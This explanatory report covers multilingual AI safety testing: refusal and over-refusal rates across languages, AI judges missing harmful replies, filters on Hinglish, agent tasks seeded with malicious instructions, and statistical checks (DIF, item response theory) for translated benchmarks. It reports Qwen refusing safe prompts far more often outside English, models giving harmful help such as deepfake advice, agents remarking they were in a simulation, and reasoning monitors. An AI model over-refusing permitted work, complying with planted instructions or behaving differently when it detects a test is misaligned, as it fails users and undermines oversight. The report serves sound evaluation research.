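| Harmfulness of replies, Llama | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| Harmfulness of replies, Qwen | 6.5 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 4.0 |

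Llama refuses significantly fewer unsafe prompts in nine of the 11 languages than in English, while its refusal rate for safe prompts doesn't change significantly in any of them. In most of the languages, Qwen refuses about as many unsafe prompts as in English. But it refuses two to nearly four times as many safe ones, a significant increase in every language.

On XSTest, Qwen refuses slightly more unsafe prompts in Hindi than in English, but it also refuses more safe ones. Subtracting its refusal rate on safe prompts from its rate on unsafe prompts gives a rough measure of how well it tells the two apart. The difference is 75.1 points in English, 64.1 in Hindi and 54.5 in Turkish, so Qwen is worse at recognising which requests are dangerous in Hindi and Turkish. Testing only the unsafe prompts would miss this problem in Hindi. On JBB-Behaviors, Qwen also refuses fewer harmful requests in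 Hindi (82%) than in English (91%), so the choice of test affects which weakness appears.

Mistranslation is unlikely to explain the 28-point drop in Llama's refusal rate in Turkish. Gemma classified 7.1% of the harmful prompts as benign in Turkish. If that rate held for XSTest and Llama answered every one of those prompts, its refusal rate would fall by about seven points. If translation had softened the requests, Llama's replies should also have been less harmful, but its harmfulness score on StrongREJECT rose from 1.5 in English to 8.0 in Turkish.

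The pattern was different on WildJailbreak, where the harmful requests are long and indirect. Llama's refusal rate rose from 28.9% in English to 56.7% in Bengali, and Qwen's from 18.9% to 60.0%. Replies that didn't refuse were also less harmful outside English, with average harmfulness scores of 51 instead of 73 for Llama and 55 instead of 73 for Qwen. Al Sahili and colleagues think the models follow long requests less competently in other languages, much as in language L, rather than behaving more safely. This doesn't fully explain the extra refusals, though. Perhaps the models miss the indirect framing but still react to alarming words they recognise.

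The researchers limited each reply to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may also have contributed. Text in other scripts tends to need more tokens, so the limit cut off more of the non-English replies. Cutting a reply short can only make it less specific and less harmful. Refusals usually come in the first sentences, so the limit should hardly affect them.

These results come from two small models released in 2024. Gemma also screened the translations and graded the replies, so a weakness in its Bengali could have affected both steps.

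### Harms that depend on place

Whether a request is harmful can depend on local law. One prompt in the joint test used T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to test whether a model would help someone break copyright law. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The copyright on Eliot's work had expired there at the start of 2016, so helping with the request would not have broken Canadian copyright law.

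Insults also vary by culture. A toxicity test translated from English may include American racial slurs that have no Hindi equivalent, and it will lack Hindi insults about caste. A model could avoid every insult in the test and still repeat those that Hindi speakers find most offensive.

Tests of over-refusal can stop working when they are translated, even if the translation is accurate. An invented example is *How do I kill a frozen program?*, which is harmless but contains a violent word. A good Hindi translator would use *बंद करना* ("to close"), which removes the violent word. The literal *मारना* ("to kill") keeps it but isn't what anyone would say. A Hinglish speaker might well ask *Program ko kill kaise karein?*, which is natural and still contains the violent word. A high score on the natural Hindi version therefore shows little about over-refusal.

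Native safety datasets start from local requests. The joint test included 48 prompts on private and sensitive information from AnswerCarefully, a dataset first written in Japanese at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. It names Japanese people, schools and celebrities, which translators from other countries found hard to translate. The Telugu prompts were translated from an English version of the Japanese, so any error in the English would carry over. An automatic judge accepted 44 of one model's 48 replies in Japanese (91.7%) and 43 in English (89.6%), a difference of one reply.

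Even a well-translated prompt may differ from what users would write. The Persian prompts were in formal Persian, but people may write to chatbots in informal Persian, which is substantially different. Canada's institute warns that prompts originally written in Persian might have given different results.

### Where people and the judge disagreed

The institutes had a third model judge every reply, and people then labelled the replies too. On average, people rated 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's as acceptable. Vij and colleagues kept the two models' scores anonymous. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, though within about 10% to 15%. On privacy, however, English did worse than some other languages.

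The judge's verdicts differed from people's most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Persian (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Japanese has far more digital text than Telugu, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

These percentages also combine minor disagreements with serious ones. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in 97% of cases, but in two of the three datasets they disagreed on whether it was a refusal in 8%. Most of the French disagreement may therefore concern what to call an acceptable reply. Missing a harmful reply is much worse, and the Japanese results show how often this happened. The table covers 400 replies from each model:

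| Label | Model 1, people | Model 1, judge | Model 2, people | Model 2, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 152 | 67 | 224 | 150 |
| Acceptable without refusing | 167 | 292 | 146 | 239 |
| Unacceptable | 81 | 41 | 30 | 11 |

The judge's acceptability labels matched people's for 90% of the first model's replies and 95% of the second's, but it missed 40 of the first model's 81 unacceptable replies and 19 of the second's 30. A judge can match people's labels on nearly all replies and still miss half of the unacceptable ones, because most replies are acceptable. Relying on this judge would give harm rates of about 10% and 3%, instead of 20% and 7.5%.

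The judge caught 51% of the first model's unacceptable replies but only 37% of the second's, so no single correction would fix both rates. If researchers measured the judge's errors on the first model and applied the resulting correction to the second, they would estimate 22 unacceptable replies instead of 30.

The judge may have missed more harmful replies than the table shows, because the Japanese annotators could see its verdicts and may sometimes have deferred to it when it accepted a reply. They could also see which model had written each reply. They never accepted a reply that the judge had rejected, which might mean that the judge raised no false alarms or that its verdicts influenced them. Japan's institute recommends hiding both the verdicts and the models' identities in future tests.

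People and the judge disagreed most often about replies that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge tended to accept these because of the warning. In one Telugu case, a model replied in English with step-by-step advice on using a deepfake of a company's spokesperson without permission. The judge accepted this because the reply ended with a short section on ethics.

The judge also had trouble recognising refusals. In Persian, it missed them unless they came at the start of the reply, and Persian refusals often begin with an explanation. Vij and colleagues report that replies in French, Japanese, Korean and Persian avoid blunt refusals, which would seem impolite. Politeness can't explain every mistake, though, because the judge also missed a Swahili refusal that began *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't").

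Sorting replies into acceptable and unacceptable can hide important differences. When someone asked about denying girls an education, the English reply strongly condemned the idea, while the Persian reply disagreed only mildly, saying that girls could benefit from education. Both counted as acceptable. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes a related criticism, that existing benchmarks check only whether a model refuses and so miss replies that go along with a user's dangerous assumption.

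Human reviewers also disagreed. Four Korean reviewers often gave different judgments, and some changed their minds when they saw a reply again. The Cantonese annotator accepted a reply explaining how to make fake videos of a public figure because the guidelines allowed it with a warning, but found the rule questionable. Annotators elsewhere rejected replies that contained warnings. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the replies. Differences between annotators could explain much of the rest.

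Safety results can also be hard to interpret when a model replies in a different language from the prompt. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and 62% of replies to one set of Japanese prompts were in English. The Telugu test shows how the model responds when a Telugu speaker writes to it, but it is weak evidence of how safe the model would be if it answered in Telugu. A developer who trained the model to reply in the user's language would need to repeat the test.

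Only four of the 33 papers that *Challenges and Recommendations* reviewed used AI judges to assess safety or toxicity. Its warning about trusting judges too readily matters most there, because missing a harmful reply may do more damage than misgrading a summary.

### Filters and code-mixed messages

A filter can miss harmful messages or block harmless ones. Gemma in effect acted as a filter when it labelled the translated prompts for Al Sahili and colleagues, and it was only slightly less accurate in Turkish (85.2%) than in English (88.7%). But accuracy on a test with many harmful prompts is a poor guide to how well a filter works in everyday use, where most messages are harmless.

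Suppose a filter checks 10,000 messages in English and 10,000 in Hinglish, and 100 in each set are harmful:

| Result | English | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 99 | 495 |
| *Accuracy* | *98.9%* | *94.8%* |

Accuracy falls by only about four points, but the filter misses three times as many harmful messages and blocks five times as many harmless ones. A test should therefore report both kinds of error separately for each way of writing.

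Hinglish can lead to either error. A student who types *Is exam ne meri jaan le li* ("This exam took my life") is complaining about a hard exam, but a filter that interprets the words literally might block the message. If a filter doesn't recognise *ni* as a spelling of *nahi* ("not"), it may interpret a statement as its opposite. A mostly English filter can also do well on a mixed test if the English words carry most of the meaning, as a mainly English model did on the mixed text in *PolyRoute*. Its scores would then overstate how well it handles the Hindi parts of real messages.

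Researchers could check whether a safety filter's decisions depend on how a message is written by taking real harmless and harmful Hinglish messages and writing each one in Devanagari, in Latin letters and in several common spellings. Hinglish speakers would label the messages and confirm that all versions mean the same thing. If the filter's decision differs between versions of a message, at least one decision is wrong.

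In the joint test, models produced mixed-language replies in every language tested except English and French. The Cantonese replies mixed Cantonese with Mandarin, and some Telugu replies switched into English. A filter that checks replies therefore has to handle mixed text even if the user wrote in only one language. Translated prompts can also become mixed by accident when translators leave English names in them. Canada's institute couldn't tell how much mixing Persian and English in the prompts had affected the Persian results.

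### Agents in nine languages

The institutes also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or file search. The European Commission reported on this work in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (July 2025), and Seah, Zheng and colleagues give the results in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). Two models attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing malicious instructions, or were so vague that the agent could easily send private data to the wrong person. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and most of the rest came from public English benchmarks.

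The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. English did slightly better overall, but only because of the larger model's results, and no language was consistently the safest.

Failing to understand a request could make a model look safe in the conversation test, but incompetence often lowers the score in the agent test. If an agent can't complete one of the vague tasks because it uses a tool incorrectly, the rules count this as a failure. When a technical fault makes it impossible to judge safety, the annotators mark the task "not applicable", but the pass rate is defined as passes divided by all tasks. With 40 passes, 40 failures and 20 tasks marked "not applicable", the pass rate would be 40%, compared with 50% if those 20 tasks were excluded.

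Agents failed to carry out around 30% of the harmless tasks in English, and Seah and colleagues saw similar trends in Hindi and other languages. Translation caused some failures, for instance when a name was translated in the task but not in the tool that had to find it. A low pass rate in Telugu therefore doesn't show that an agent is more willing to commit fraud in Telugu. The lower scores for agents than for conversations are also hard to interpret, because the two tests score incompetence in nearly opposite ways.

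One AI judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. The disagreement rates are well above those in the earlier test, and Seah and colleagues conclude that agents are harder for AI judges to assess. Part of the increase may instead have arisen because the institutes now kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet. If seeing the verdicts had influenced annotators in the earlier test, hiding them would increase disagreement even if the judges were equally accurate.

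### Dangerous capabilities, deception and reasoning

Tests of dangerous capabilities usually concern larger threats than fraud and data leaks, such as help with building weapons or carrying out major cyberattacks. The language-by-language analyses in the agent exercise deal with fraud and leaks, and the exercise had a separate part on cybersecurity.

If a developer tests a dangerous capability only in English, how much the missing languages matter depends on what the developer claims. An English result is often a reasonable guide to the most a model could help someone do, because models tend to be most capable in English and a user can translate the answer. A low score in Giriama wouldn't be reassuring, since the model might be unable to read the questions. But an English result is not a reliable guide for tasks that depend on another language, such as writing a convincing fraudulent message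 to Giriama speakers.

To claim that a model reliably refuses dangerous requests, a developer needs to know how it behaves in the language where it refuses them least often, and testing only in English can't show which language that is.

Deception is harder to test outside English, because a model that misunderstands a question can appear to lie. Suppose a company instructs a chatbot to sell a product, and a customer asks in Hindi whether the product is safe for children. If the chatbot wrongly says yes, it may be hiding a risk, or it may have misread the product information. Researchers could ask the same question in Hindi when the chatbot has no reason to mislead anyone. If it then answers correctly, deception is a more plausible explanation for the earlier answer. Without this check, a weak model could appear more deceptive in Hindi than in English merely because it makes more mistakes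 in Hindi.

In the agent test, agents also had to write down their reasoning, some of it outside English, before using a tool. Annotators checked whether this reasoning was consistent with the agent's actions and final reply. An agent that carried out a harmful task while claiming to refuse would fail this check. In every language, at least 84% of outputs were consistent. In some English cases, agents remarked that they were in a simulation, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Seah and colleagues didn't count such remarks in the other languages.

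Developers can also have a second model, a monitor, check the reasoning for signs of harmful plans. Whether testing the monitor in English is enough depends on the language in which the first model reasons. The reasoning models tested on CodeMixQA reasoned in English, but one of the agents kept to the language of the task in up to 98% of cases, and in only about half of the Telugu ones. A monitor for that agent would have to recognise harmful plans in both Telugu and English, and its accuracy in English wouldn't show whether it can.

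## How can one check that a test works alike in two languages?

Exam boards faced this question long before AI developers did. International surveys such as PISA compare the mathematics scores of pupils who read the questions in dozens of languages. The usual guide to such work is the International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017). Only five of its 18 guidelines cover developing the new version. Three cover what to settle before starting, four cover confirming that the versions are equivalent, and six cover administration, scoring and interpretation, and documentation. The National Research Council's *Methodological Advances in Cross-National Surveys of Educational Achievement* (2002) lists nine steps for adapting exams, drawn from the Commission's earlier guidelines, and uses a comparison of American and Chinese mathematics results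 to show why translation needs great care.

A translated test must be checked separately because even an accurate translation can be easier or harder than the original. For example, the word for "each" in the desk question might be rare in one language and common in another. In translated aptitude tests for people, Allalouf and colleagues found that items changed in difficulty because of their wording, format or how familiar their content was.

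### Equal ability, unequal scores

The property that exam boards try to confirm is measurement invariance. If *θ* is a test-taker's ability, an item is invariant between English and another language, L, when

*Pr(correct | θ, English) = Pr(correct | θ, L)*

for every value of *θ*. An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning, or DIF.

A difference in the percentage of correct answers is not enough to show differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose models that are strong in a language solve an item 90% of the time and models that are weak in it 60% of the time, whether the language is English or L. If 150 of 200 models are strong in English but only 50 of 200 are strong in L, 82.5% of the English answers will be right and 67.5% of the L answers. The item is equally fair in both languages, and the 15-point gap comes entirely from the models' weaker ability in L.

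The Mantel-Haenszel test therefore compares answers only within groups of similar ability. Suppose that the L version of the desk question uses a rare word for "each", and that models give these answers:

| Group | Right in English | Wrong in English | Right in L | Wrong in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models | 90 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Weak models | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

For each group, let *A* and *B* be the numbers of right and wrong answers in English, *C* and *D* the numbers of right and wrong answers in L, and *N* the total. The common odds ratio is

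*α = Σ(A·D/N) / Σ(B·C/N)*

which here is (13.5 + 18)/(3.5 + 8), or 2.74. Among models of similar ability, the odds of a right answer are 2.74 times as high in English as in L.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts this ratio to its delta scale by multiplying the natural logarithm by −2.35. The result is −2.37, and the minus sign means the item is harder in L. ETS usually treats a result as large if its absolute value is at least 1.5 and statistically significantly greater than 1.

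This rule can miss large effects. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that it often fails to detect DIF even in large samples, partly because an item whose true value is exactly 1.5 will come out below the cut-off about half the time. The Mantel-Haenszel test can also miss an item that is harder in L for weak models but easier for strong ones, because the two effects partly cancel.

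### Why models are harder to match than pupils

When pupils are tested, different people usually take each language version, and researchers match them by total score. The same AI model can take both versions and, unlike a pupil, can start the second with no memory of the first. But each model then gives a pair of answers to every question, and the usual Mantel-Haenszel significance test assumes that answers are independent.

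Comparing each model's results in English with its own results in L can also mislead, because a model that is strong in English may be weak in L, and that weakness would look like DIF on almost every item. Matching models on their total score in each language avoids this problem but hides any fault that affects the whole test. For example, a scoring program that can't read Bengali digits lowers the total along with the individual items, so the fault could easily look like low ability in a DIF analysis.

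Models are also few, and many are closely related because they are modified versions of the same base model. If 100 models come from five families of 20, and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as ten unrelated models. This is why Thellmann and colleagues left out one family at a time in *Gold vs. Translation*.

The hardest problem is that matching models on ability requires items that work alike in both languages, and those are the items the analysis is meant to find. Exam statisticians often calculate the total score, remove the items flagged for DIF, and calculate it again. Zwick found that this improves detection when most of the DIF favors the same group, but can make it worse when the effects are balanced. Translation faults tend to make items harder, so the method should often help with translated benchmarks, though not much if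 most of the items are faulty.

### What happened with two translated benchmarks

Little work of this kind exists for language models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, describe theirs as the first systematic study they know of. Item response theory estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of items together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its fullest version here, the chance of a correct answer is

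*P = c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − b))*

where *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is its discrimination (how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones), *c* is the chance that even a very weak model gets it right, and *σ* turns the result into a probability. The simplest version sets *a* to 1 and *c* to 0. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty then has a 50% chance, and a model one unit stronger has a 73% chance.

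Dhar and colleagues ran 102 open-weight models on MGSM in 11 languages and 103 on 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages, and estimated each question's properties separately for each language. On MGSM, the questions' difficulty rankings had an average correlation of 0.50 between languages. The correlation was 0.67 for English and Spanish but only 0.19 for French and Telugu, so knowing which questions are hard in French does little to predict which are hard in Telugu.

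Discrimination, or how well a question separates strong models from weak ones, agreed far less between languages, with an average correlation of about 0.10. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and compared the estimates within one language, the correlation was 0.61, so chance can't explain most of the disagreement. A question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Japanese.

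To look for DIF, they used the quarter of the questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors, which put English and the other language on a common scale. They then tested the remaining questions, with a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged questions. On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions, or about 90 of 187, differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The share ranged from 34% to 63% across languages and was highest in Swahili and Telugu. On Global MMLU, it was 21% in Spanish, 22% in French, 27% in Japanese and 69% in Swahili.

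Across all MGSM questions, with or without significant DIF, the average shift was 1.14 units of difficulty. If a question becomes harder by that much, a model with a 50% chance of answering it correctly in English has a 24% chance in the other language. The average shift is about 2.7 on the ETS scale, well over the cut-off for a large effect, although random error in the estimates somewhat inflates this average.

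These figures don't mean that half the translations are wrong. In the study by Peter and colleagues, correcting the French MGSM questions raised scores by 7 to 10 points, equivalent to 18 to 25 questions, whereas the lowest DIF rate in any language is equivalent to 64 questions. Number formats may explain some of the remaining DIF, because they affect only certain answers. The models may also know some words better than others, especially as they all have fewer than 20 billion parameters. Repeating the analysis on the corrected questions would show how much of the DIF came from faulty items.

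The choice of anchors is another reason for caution. Dhar and colleagues chose them for their stability in the same data, and no bilingual reader confirmed that they were fair. If a scoring fault made every Telugu question harder by the same amount, the anchors would be harder too, and the fault would not show up in the analysis.

Difficulty ranks agreed better between languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, yet science, technology and mathematics had the highest share of DIF, at 45.1%, compared with 23.5% in the humanities. Both can be true if science questions vary widely in difficulty, because a question can then be much harder in one language without changing rank.

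DIF distorted model rankings much less. Dhar and colleagues chose half of each benchmark's questions by their difficulty in one language, then ranked models on that half in another language. These rankings typically had a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking for MGSM and 0.88 for Global MMLU. A random half of MGSM does about as well, so the selection method contributed little. Still, the result suggests that uneven items distort comparisons of one model's scores in Swahili and English more than comparisons of two models in Swahili.

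### How little a small gap proves

Item response theory helps little with the strongest models on an easy test, because they make too few mistakes to show which questions are harder. On the corrected MGSM, GPT-5 got one of 250 problems wrong in English and four wrong in French, a gap of 1.2 points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a gap. It uses only the questions that a model got right in one language and wrong in the other, since the rest don't contribute to the gap.

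If the five errors are on five different questions, each of those questions favours one language. If neither language were harder, each question would be equally likely to favour English or French, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, is

*p = 2 × (1 + 5)/2⁵ = 0.375*

A gap this large would therefore appear in more than a third of such comparisons even if French were no harder than English. If GPT-5's English error is on a question it also missed in French, then it answered three questions correctly only in English and none correctly only in French, and *p* is 0.25.

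With 250 questions, a gap under 2.4 points cannot be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if every question with a different result favours English, there must be at least six such questions for *p* to fall below 0.05.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the languages are equal. With one English error and four French ones, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about one point in favour of French to nearly four points in favour of English. A developer could fairly claim that GPT-5 is at most four points worse in French on these problems, but not that it is equally good. Such intervals assume that the questions are sound.

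### A checking procedure

The order of these steps matters because a fault at one step can make the later results meaningless.

1. State the claim and the largest gap that would still be acceptable. An example is "The model solves arithmetic problems in L at most four points less often than in English." Deciding on the four points before seeing the results prevents anyone from choosing a limit that the model happens to meet.

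2. Sample the language people use. Collect real messages, with the writers' permission, and match the test to their scripts, mixture of languages and spelling.

3. Have speakers check every item. Two people should work separately, without knowing which items the models failed. Checking a sample is not enough for a close comparison. If 100 of 250 items turn out to be sound, up to about 3% of the whole test could still be faulty. That is seven or eight items, and six can be enough to create a significant gap. Software can do a first pass, as in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, where automatic checks and corrections come before review by native speakers.

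4. Test answer extraction and graders in each language. Give the scoring program correct answers in every number format and spelling that speakers use, along with some wrong answers. For an LLM judge, compare its verdicts with human labels to estimate both of its error rates. This has to come before any DIF analysis, which can miss a scoring fault that affects the whole test.

5. Include the control conditions. Give the model the same questions in English, in L, in mixed text and in romanised mixed text, with equivalent instructions. Versions with new numbers help to detect dependence on the published questions. Asking a few speakers to answer the questions shows whether people can solve them.

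6. Report the uncertainty. Publish the result for each item, an interval for each gap and the number of comparisons. If enough unrelated models are available, look for DIF and show the flagged items to speakers. Remove an item only if they can identify a fault in it. Removing every item that models find harder in L would also remove the evidence of a real weakness.

### How much work is one language?

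The effort of checking depends partly on how many people have to read each item. For *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues had three professionals label 100 items in each language as culturally sensitive or not. All three agreed on 91% of the Estonian items but only 65% of the Norwegian ones, so relying on one reader can be risky even when the question seems simple.

The estimate below is for a new 250-item arithmetic test in a low-resource language. The five minutes for grading each reply are based on Watts and colleagues' estimate for Indian languages, and the other times are rough assumptions.

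| Task | Amount of work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Label real messages by script, language and spelling | 500 messages, 1 minute each, one person | 8 |
| Translate the items | 250 items, 15 minutes each, one person | 63 |
| Check the translations | 250 items, 10 minutes each, two people | 83 |
| Settle disagreements | 60 items, 15 minutes each, two people | 30 |
| Write mixed and romanised versions | 500 versions, 5 minutes each, one person | 42 |
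| Grade replies to test the scoring | 200 replies, 5 minutes each, two people | 33 |
| *Total* | | *about 260* |

This is six or seven weeks of full-time work for one person, although at least two people have to share it. Recruitment, training and a trial with speakers would add to that, so a more realistic total may be 300 to 400 hours. At an assumed 20 dollars an hour, the speakers' pay would be 6,000 to 8,000 dollars. In a language such as Giriama, finding people who can translate technical terms may take longer than the work itself.

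Most of these hours are needed only once. For each new model, speakers would mainly have to repeat the 33 hours of grading, because a scoring program or judge may make different mistakes on the new model's replies.
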